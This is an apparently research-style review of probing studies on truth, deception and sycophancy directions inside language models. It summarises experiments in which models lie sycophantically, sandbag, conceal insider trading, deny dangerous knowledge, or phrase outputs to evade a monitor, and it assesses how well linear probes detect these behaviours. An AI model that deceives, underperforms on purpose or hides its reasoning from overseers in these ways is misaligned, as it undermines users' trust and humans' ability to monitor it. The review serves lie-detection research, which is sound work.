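Truth occupies a plane in the table, but its reading dimension is one, because the general direction alone classifies all four statements correctly. The plane is also reducible if all four kinds of statement are equally common, because its two coordinates are then statistically independent. That makes them two one-dimensional features under the definition that Engels and colleagues used for the days of the week.

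The polarity coordinate may represent whether the city and country are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. In the table, it is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France and negative whenever it pairs Paris with Japan. Marks and Tegmark suggested such a feature, which they called "close association", to explain why affirmative and negated statements separate differently. A model could first look up whether the city and country belong together and then account for the "not".

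### How the plane changes between layers

If that is what happens, the polarity direction should be strong in early layers and weaker later. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. Up to layer 10, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they worked on negated statements too.

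Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more and the polarity direction's share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects "a stage of transition" in the model's processing.

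This supports the idea that the model retrieves the association first and processes the negation afterwards, but doesn't prove it, because Poulis and colleagues measured variance and trained probes without intervening on either direction. A direct test would remove the polarity direction at layer 7 and check whether the general direction still appears at layer 16.

Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct and ended the prompt with "Answer:", the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statement. Without the final "Answer:", the question had little effect. The model is about to reply after "Answer:", so the new probes may partly reflect the word it is about to produce. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compared truth directions for statements with and without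 added context in four models. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers but converged in the middle ones.

Probes can also fail on statements harder than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these claims, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The two-city probe may have learned a shortcut, since a model can check two cities without counting. The researchers did not train one probe on both tasks, so a direction that works for both may still exist.

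### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested transfer across a wider range of statements, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They built datasets for five types of truth:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as the conclusion of a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
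- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong.

They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, technology and mathematics, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user, they counted this as a lie. They paired each lie with a case with the same question and biography where the user agreed with the model's original answer and the model kept it. The 70B model lied in this way 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident in its original answer.

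In the other new dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because the user has asked for false ones. A true statement here is arguably disobedient rather than dishonest, but the dataset still separates literal truth from what the user expects.

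Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dataset with reversed expectations. On the reversed dataset, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for honesty, as Ying and colleagues define it, would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 means that the probes measured neither.

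In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the reversed dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A score below 0.5 is expected, because the probe had learned to count true statements as lies. The instruction to be dishonest reverses the label, much as "not" did in the example about Paris.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, including three existing tests of lying for a goal. It performed about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. At least one direction therefore works for every dataset, so the reading dimension across them is one, even though training on one dataset at a time doesn't find such a direction.

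The shared direction could represent whether the model is doing what the situation calls for, or combine several unrelated signals that each happen to work on some of the data. It can't represent literal truth, because a true statement has to score as honest in most of the datasets and as a lie in the reversed one.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

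### Covariance-weighted similarity

Plain cosine similarity did not explain which probes transferred. It was near zero for most pairs, including both a pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 (from definitional to empirical truth) and one with 0.60 (from sycophancy to definitional truth). Ying and colleagues used a weighted version instead. For two probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

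where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. Directions along which the activations hardly vary then count for little.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 9 and 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a plain cosine of (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is (9 − 0.25)/(9 + 0.25) = 0.95. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second entry, which is nearly constant, so they rank examples in almost the same order.

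Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. On five kinds of artificial data, it always explained at least 95%, while the plain cosine sometimes explained as little as 1%.

Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation for this close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The numerator, aᵀΣb, is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Because b was trained on the test dataset, its scores separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly there. If a's scores correlate strongly with b's, they will too.

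The measure is still useful because it shows that a near-zero cosine between two truth probes is weak evidence about whether they agree. But calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the target dataset, so it can't predict whether a lie detector will work on a kind of lie for which nobody has examples.

### General, shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions form a spectrum. Some work for all types of truth, some for several and some for only one. To find these directions, they adapted INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They trained probes first on all the datasets, then on smaller groups, and finally on single datasets.

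The first general direction classified logical statements with 85% accuracy and insider trading with 100%, and the next few also worked well across datasets. After the researchers removed the general and shared directions, the remaining ones were accurate on their own datasets and close to chance on most others. The main text lists five directions for all datasets, three for one smaller group, six for another, and four for each single dataset. The appendix gives a different sequence of five, three, four and ten directions before those for single datasets.

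These numbers may be higher than the number of truth features in the model, because INLP can return many directions for a label that needs only one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal way to erase a concept, but say they use it because it finds several accurate perpendicular directions.

Whether a direction counts as general or specific also depends on how many probes we train on all the datasets together before training separate ones. Suppose the difference between true and false is (2, 1, 0) in one dataset and (2, 0, 1) in another. The direction (1, 0, 0) works for both. Removing it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we now train separate probes, we find two specific directions, each useless for the other dataset. If we instead train another joint probe, we can find (0, 1, 1)/√2, which also works for both. Removing that direction too leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) in one dataset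 and (0, −0.5, 0.5) in the other, so we would have two general directions and a third that reverses between the datasets.

The example also shows that a probe can fail to transfer even when a common direction exists. A probe trained only on the first dataset might use (0, 1, 0), which would classify that dataset well and fail completely on the second. The first dataset contains no evidence that (1, 0, 0) is the better choice.

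It is just as hard to show that a common direction reflects a common concept. If the differences between true and false in n datasets are linearly independent, there is always a direction w with

w·d₁ = w·d₂ = … = w·dₙ = 1,

where dᵢ is the difference for dataset i. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, ten differences are almost certain to be independent, even if they have nothing to do with one another. The averages can therefore always be separated by one direction. Individual examples might still overlap, so the high accuracy of the joint probe is a real finding. But it would be possible even if the model had ten unrelated features and no general notion of truth.

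A harder test is whether a probe trained on many datasets works on a new one. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that they transferred much better than probes trained on one. This is better evidence for something shared across datasets, because a direction fitted to unrelated features would not be expected to work on new data.

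There is also good evidence that the types of truth do not all differ from false statements along exactly the same direction. In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes retrained on the other types stayed nearly perfect on their own data. If all types shared one direction, erasing one type would have erased the others too. The retrained probes still transferred to some types but no longer to others. This result doesn't depend on a chosen number of removal rounds.

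Vicidomini argues that the number of dimensions depends on what a model knows. On 45 well-known facts, the main direction of difference between true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.938, and a logistic probe reached 0.989. On a mixture of harder facts and common misconceptions, the scores fell to 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini interprets a larger gap as a sign that truth is spread over more dimensions. But a logistic probe also scores activations along a single direction, so the gap shows that the main direction is not the best one for classification, which can happen however many dimensions truth has.

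### Base models and chat models

Sycophantic lying may be hard to detect partly because of the training that turns models into assistants. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have only learned to continue text. In the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on the types of truth other than ethical truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models.

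They suggest this change might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison doesn't test that explanation, because chat training changes many things at once and the researchers did not alter the geometry to see whether behaviour changed. In Qwen models, the pattern appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly. Since 0.74 is still poor for a lie detector, chat training can't be the only reason sycophantic lies are hard to detect.

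### Small effects when steering

To find out whether Llama 3.1 8B uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered it on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

Steering along directions for single datasets increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, these changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. Such small changes rarely reverse an answer. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

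Most of the specific directions that helped did so by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones with no role of its own. That would fit the argument about independent differences. However, the test covered only factual questions, while the general direction also had to work for sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction reduced the difference between the two answers even more than the general one did, so including it in the mixture could be enough to explain the harm.

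The method used to fit the directions could explain why every effect was so small. The directions came from logistic probes, which had steered Llama 2 13B much less effectively than differences in means. The method can't explain why specific directions did better than the general one, because all of them were fitted the same way.

In other experiments, truth directions had a larger effect on whether a model labels a given statement true or false. Marks and Tegmark nearly reversed these labels with a single direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports cones of several directions that also control these labels. As with refusal, finding a cone doesn't show that several dimensions are necessary. A direction that changes how a model labels a statement also doesn't necessarily help it recall the right answer to a question.

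### True, false and neither

All these probes classify statements as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that a model can't judge because they concern invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained three kinds of probe in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. One kind separates true statements from all others, another does the same for false statements, and the third does so for statements that are neither.

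Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the cosine similarity between the directions for true and false was above −1, the value for exact opposites. They also calculated the effective rank of the two directions, which is close to 1 if they lie on the same line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.93 with their own method and 1.73 with a standard classifier. They conclude that true and false span a subspace rather than being two ends of one axis.

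The invented statements could produce this result by themselves. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1). The true and false averages are then exact opposites. But subtracting the average of the other two groups gives (1.5, −0.5) for true statements and (−1.5, −0.5) for false ones. These two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.8 rather than −1, because each probe also separates its group from the invented statements.

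A model may therefore need a second dimension to represent that it can't judge a statement, even though one dimension separates true statements from false ones. This matters for any detector with only two labels. The two-label probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

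## Strategic deception

A detector for false statements may not detect deception, because an honest speaker can be mistaken and a dishonest one can mislead by leaving out part of the truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), this requires a model to represent its own situation, pursue goals and keep track of what others believe. A truth direction could contribute to these abilities but wouldn't be enough to produce them.

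### Why deception is hard to label

To find a direction for deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack such examples, because the label depends on a model's beliefs and goals as well as what it writes.

A misleading response may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. Telling the two apart often requires observing several situations. A dog that whines at the door only to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably learned a habit and isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor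 penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may only have learned phrasing that earned rewards.

Many tests also involve role-play. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They have the same doubt about a well-known insider-trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip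 anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

A prompt may change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count a contradictory answer in another as a lie. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from a different company, they found it very hard to make the model drop this identity. They suspect the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

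Deception is easier to label when a model writes out a plan to deceive in its chain of thought. But a probe trained only on such cases might detect the written plan and miss deception that the model never spells out. Even perfect labels might not lead to a direction for deception. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may have no internal feature for that attack, because each instance can result from a separate search through possible moves. They expect reflex-like deception in particular to rely on a different mechanism for each behaviour.

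### A probe trained on instructions

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by using the instruction as the label. The researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. After either instruction, they inserted the same simple statement as the model's response, for example one about blue whales. They trained a logistic probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had been given. Most of the work on deception directions starts from this probe.

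The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. A partial statement such as "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction has changed the model's activations.

Although its training data contained no incentive to deceive and nobody to deceive, the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. This suggests that being told to deceive and deceiving in pursuit of a goal change activations in overlapping ways.

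The probe also gave high scores to some completely honest responses. Parrack and colleagues (2025) later confirmed that such probes often flag fiction and roleplay. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. The honest and dishonest instructions both ask the model to pretend, but only the dishonest one asks it to act out of character, so the probe could learn to detect a departure from the model's usual role.

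### Two thousand probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which choices in this method matter. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

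The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the content of particular statements. The design makes some difference of this kind likely, because each fact appears after both the honest and the dishonest instruction, so its subject can't help the probe distinguish them. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and the researchers compared dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers. The percentages don't show how many dimensions deception has, because probes trained with different instructions could be better or worse estimates of the same direction.

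The researchers wrote 16 of the instruction pairs to match types of deception in an existing taxonomy, such as white lies, concealment, bluffing and fake evidence. They then compared three ways of choosing a probe, using ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive responses:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
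| The best of the 16 types, chosen separately for each dataset | 0.797 |

The original instructions worked almost perfectly (0.984) when the model had to convince a user of something false, but reached only 0.518 on sandbagging. They reached 0.374 on a part of MASK that pressures the model to lie about facts it knows, so honest responses usually scored higher than deceptive ones. A probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same part.

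In one example, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation, even if this meant omitting information. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes, the model told the truth. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth correctly scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may respond to the model departing from what its role requires. Ying and colleagues saw a similar reversal after instructing a model to be dishonest.

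### Why the best score per dataset is a ceiling

Natarajan and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.797 by running all the probes on each dataset and reporting the highest score. Choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception one is trying to detect, so the figure does not describe a detector that anyone could use on a new kind of deception.

Choosing the best probe after seeing the test scores also overstates how well it performs. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.7, and we compare them on 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, the size of the smallest dataset. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would be about 0.83 on average. The real overestimate is smaller because all the probes score the same responses and most of the datasets are larger.

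To measure how much of the ranking was luck, the researchers repeatedly split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was among the top three in 67%. Many of the differences between probes are therefore real. But on the MASK questions that prompt a model to repeat an earlier lie, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20. One of the largest reported gains, from 0.565 to 0.727, comes from that dataset.

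Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether one can choose the right probe in advance. They created 16 artificial datasets by prompting the model to practise, or not to practise, each type of deception, with different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 datasets. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes on 8 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but not reliably. On some datasets, including those for evasion and hoaxes, many probes did well, which suggests that the types share a signal. The test was also easier than the ten main datasets, because the model was following instructions to deceive, as in training, and the researchers knew which type they had asked for.

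The 16 types don't correspond to 16 directions. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The remaining probes formed two looser groups, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, except the one for fake evidence, which fit in neither. Even a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with one underlying signal, because two probes would correlate that strongly if 53% of the variance in each one's scores came from a shared signal and the rest from independent noise.

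Natarajan and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. These probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so a single direction can separate honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly in those nine. The ceiling of 0.797 therefore applies only to choosing among the instruction-trained probes.

### Fewer components, still one direction

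Even if each dataset has a direction that detects deception well, a probe trained on another dataset may not find it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on short roleplays in which the model had a chance to lie, then applied it to three of the tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging, 0.706 when the model reported its trades to a manager, and 0.874 when the manager asked it to confirm that it had not used inside information.

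They then calculated the first 100 principal components of the roleplay activations. Probes trained on each test's own data, using only these components, reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the necessary information. Next, they selected components one at a time. At each step, they trained probes on the roleplays, using the components already selected plus one new candidate, and kept the candidate that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target test. They stopped when no candidate improved it by more than 0.001, which took 8 to 15 components on average. On held-out examples, this selection raised the AUROC by 0.22 for the trading reports and 0.23 for sandbagging.

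Using less information can improve a probe's transfer, as an invented example shows. Suppose one component tracks whether a response begins with "No" and another tracks evasiveness. On these two components, deceptive roleplays differ from honest ones by (3, 1) on average, while deceptive trading reports differ from honest ones by (−1, 1). A difference-in-means probe trained on the roleplays has weights proportional to (3, 1). On the reports, it separates the averages by 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so deceptive reports score lower than honest ones on average. With only the second component, the separation is 1, and deceptive reports score higher.

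The number of components is easy to mistake for the number of dimensions of deception. But a logistic probe that uses k components p₁, …, p_k with weights w₁, …, w_k calculates

w₁(p₁·x) + … + w_k(p_k·x) = (w₁p₁ + … + w_kp_k)·x,

plus a constant. The right-hand side measures the activation along a single direction. Eight to 15 components are therefore enough to contain a good direction, but the probe still reads only one. If we rotated the axes so that one of them lay along that direction, a single component would do. The count depends on the choice of axes and on when the search stops, so it says where a good direction lies and not how many dimensions deception has.

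The search used labels from the target tests, so its results are an upper bound too. Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without those labels, by having a language model describe what each component seemed to represent in the roleplays and rate how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. One high-rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap to the search. On sandbagging, it reached only 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap.

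After removing responses that another model had judged ambiguous, Yoo and Skapars had 59 honest and 172 deceptive roleplays. With 231 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many directions separate the two groups perfectly, and the roleplays alone aren't enough to determine which will transfer. Across the four datasets, 38% of responses were ambiguous, so the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues describe affected much of the data.

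### Deception with and without instructions

In the roleplays and the insider-trading test, the model has an opportunity to deceive, whereas in most training sets it is instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two situations in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed prompts, the model received a fact and an instruction to answer honestly, fabricate (assert something false) or omit relevant information. In the spontaneous prompts, it received a fact and a reason to hide it. For example, the model compiled a factory's safety logs and learned that reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. A user then asked whether a worker had been hurt. Another language model judged whether the answer was honest.

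Luikham calculated difference-in-means directions from response tokens. At layer 35, the directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.519, and those for instructed and spontaneous omission had a similarity of 0.435. The similarity between random directions would typically be about 0.011 in magnitude. The two settings therefore share a component, though the directions are far from identical.

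Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way. A probe trained on spontaneous responses reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on honest and deceptive responses) on instructed responses and 93% on new spontaneous ones. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous responses. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also works on more obvious cases. Noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on features specific to the spontaneous prompts.

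The asymmetry was larger when probes had to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. Probes trained on spontaneous responses identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed responses identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although they identified nearly every honest answer.

Steering gave a different ranking. Luikham added or subtracted directions in layers 19–32 and had a language model rate the responses for each type of deception from 0 to 100. These are the results on spontaneous prompts:

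| Intervention | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Subtract the instructed direction | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Subtract the spontaneous direction | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Add the instructed direction | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Add the spontaneous direction | 45.9 | 87.8 |

The instructed direction had a larger effect on fabrication, and the spontaneous direction had a slightly larger effect on omission. On prompts that instructed the model to deceive, the instructed directions suppressed both fabrication and omission more than the spontaneous directions did. Spontaneous fabrication was rare to begin with, so Luikham also counted how many of the fabricated answers became honest. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of them honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. These figures come from a small number of scenarios.

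Directions found from instructed deception could stop spontaneous deception even if the two use different mechanisms. These directions come from contrasting prompts that order the model to deceive with prompts that order it to be honest, so subtracting one may have the same effect as telling the model to answer honestly. Ablation would be more informative, because it removes the direction where it is already present without pushing the model towards honesty.

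### Detecting in one place, steering from another

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model started to answer. Probes at that token barely detected deception in the spontaneous setting, with a balanced accuracy of 53% and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 93% balanced accuracy on the response tokens. The instructed and spontaneous directions at that token were also nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, even though both could change the model's behaviour.

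These results conflict less than they seem to. If the scores for honest and deceptive cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.60 means that their averages are about 0.37 standard deviations apart, which is too little to classify individual prompts reliably. But Luikham scaled each direction to a standard length before steering, so a direction with a small average difference could push the model as hard as one with a large difference. The direction might also represent a feature of the scenario that encourages deception, such as the size of a fine. Strengthening that feature could make the model deceive even if the direction is a poor guide to whether any one answer is deceptive.

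The result may not apply to other tasks. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that activations recorded before an agent's decision did predict whether it would later deceive. Steering selected cases also raised honesty from a baseline of 50%, but only up to a certain strength. Beyond that, more runs became invalid. The study's labels describe what the agent did, and the paper cautions against treating the signals as direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

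### Several kinds of deception or narrow training data

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. No single type of training lie worked best on every test, and mixing all three was never best. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, a logistic probe scored 0.84 when the model lied about what it was, but only 0.13 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model's representation of this second kind of lie is inverted relative to that of an ordinary fabrication.

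The reversal is real but may have a simpler explanation. When the model answers honestly about dangerous knowledge, it admits to having it, while its lie looks like a cautious refusal. A probe that partly detects harmful or incautious text would therefore rank the honest answers as more deceptive. The researchers note that refusal and harmful content may be mixed up with deception in these data. Adding a polarity direction, as Bürger and colleagues did for negated statements, did not fix the problem, and neither did allowing non-linear combinations of features.

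The joint probe of Ying and colleagues also detected insider trading, sandbagging and roleplayed lies, but they had trained it on examples from every dataset they tested. Mixed training failed for Moustafa and colleagues, whose mixture contained none of the four kinds of lie in the test. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Varied training examples help only if they separate deception from the features that accompany it in the test cases.

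In Luikham's results, a single direction learned from spontaneous responses detected both spontaneous and instructed deception with at least 93% balanced accuracy. One dimension is therefore enough to detect deception in both datasets at that accuracy, even though the directions learned separately from each setting have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception, which must be at least partly because of their training data. The training data must also at least partly explain the low scores for identifying the type of deception, since probes trained on spontaneous responses could distinguish the types in both settings.

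Fabrication and omission are better candidates for separate kinds of deception. One direction is enough to distinguish honesty from deception, while distinguishing honesty, fabrication and omission from one another can take two, as one would expect with three classes. However, fabricated and incomplete answers also contain different words, so probes on the response tokens may partly detect what the model wrote. Matched probes did better in the artificial test by Natarajan and colleagues, which is further evidence that types of deception differ but doesn't show that they work through different mechanisms.

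Larger counts are less informative. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported 20 deception directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. They counted these with INLP, which overcounts when the label is yes/no. For deceptive examples, they asked the models to argue for wrong answers, and they doubt that these arguments capture true deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists 112 learned features that could each switch a response between "deceptive" and "non-deceptive". That experiment counted any response that did not reveal a secret key as deceptive, which would include an open refusal to share the key. Many of the features could also affect the same decision.

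A deception probe may sometimes fail because there is no deception to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes gave higher scores to one deliberately underperforming model than to the same model after a password unlocked its full abilities, but they failed on another underperforming model. Smith and colleagues argue that password-locked models probably follow a trained reflex, so a probe's success or failure on them is weak evidence about strategic deception.

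To show that two kinds of deception need separate control, researchers would have to ablate the direction for one and find that the model still engages in the other. Luikham's directions for fabrication and omission would be good first candidates for this test, but the reported experiments steer each type only with its own directions.

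## Sycophancy

A sycophantic model may repeat a user's false claim, flatter the user, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. If each of these behaviours has its own direction, "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, each of which may have only one dimension. This is different from finding that a single behaviour, such as repeating false claims, takes several directions to read or control. Most of the evidence that sycophancy has several parts concerns separate behaviours.

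### Agreement, praise and giving way

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer. For example, a user might say what they believe 18 − 12 is and ask for the model's answer.

| User's claim | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
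| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", and can accompany any of these answers. Giving way under pushback means changing an answer after the user questions it, as when the model switches from 6 to 5 after the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied agreement and praise with nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight adapted from the factual statements of Marks and Tegmark. They independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply contained praise. A model may repeat a false claim because it can't answer the question correctly, so they kept only questions it could answer without the user's claim. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the most probable alternative, and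 at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct.

Researchers took activations at the end of each reply and calculated a difference in means for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, comparing replies that showed each behaviour with all the others. For each behaviour, they then extracted the main direction shared by nine datasets. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the two directions partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

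### How much follows from the labels

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the claim the model repeats is true. A model that represents agreement and truth separately would therefore produce two directions even if it had no feature for sycophancy.

Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, while the second is s if the reply is true and −s if it is false. Genuine agreement is then at (1, s) and sycophantic agreement at (1, −s). Correct disagreement is at (−1, s) and incorrect disagreement at (−1, −s). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives a direction proportional to (1, −s) for sycophantic agreement and (1, s) for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity is

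(1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

The same formula described affirmative and negated truth directions. With s = 0.07 the similarity is 0.99, and with s = 0.93 it is 0.07. The similarity that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured could therefore fall in the middle layers because the truth of the reply becomes more prominent there, and it would rise again in later layers if the truth became less prominent. In early layers, their directions separated agreement from disagreement but hardly distinguished the two kinds of agreement, as this explanation predicts.

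The truth entry in this example may differ from the truth directions for plain statements, since probes trained on plain statements barely detected the sycophantic lies in the study by Ying and colleagues. Vennemeyer and colleagues also do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that factual sycophancy and lying rely on the same small set of attention heads in 12 models. But Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, point out that contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, as that study does, probably finds heads for truthfulness.

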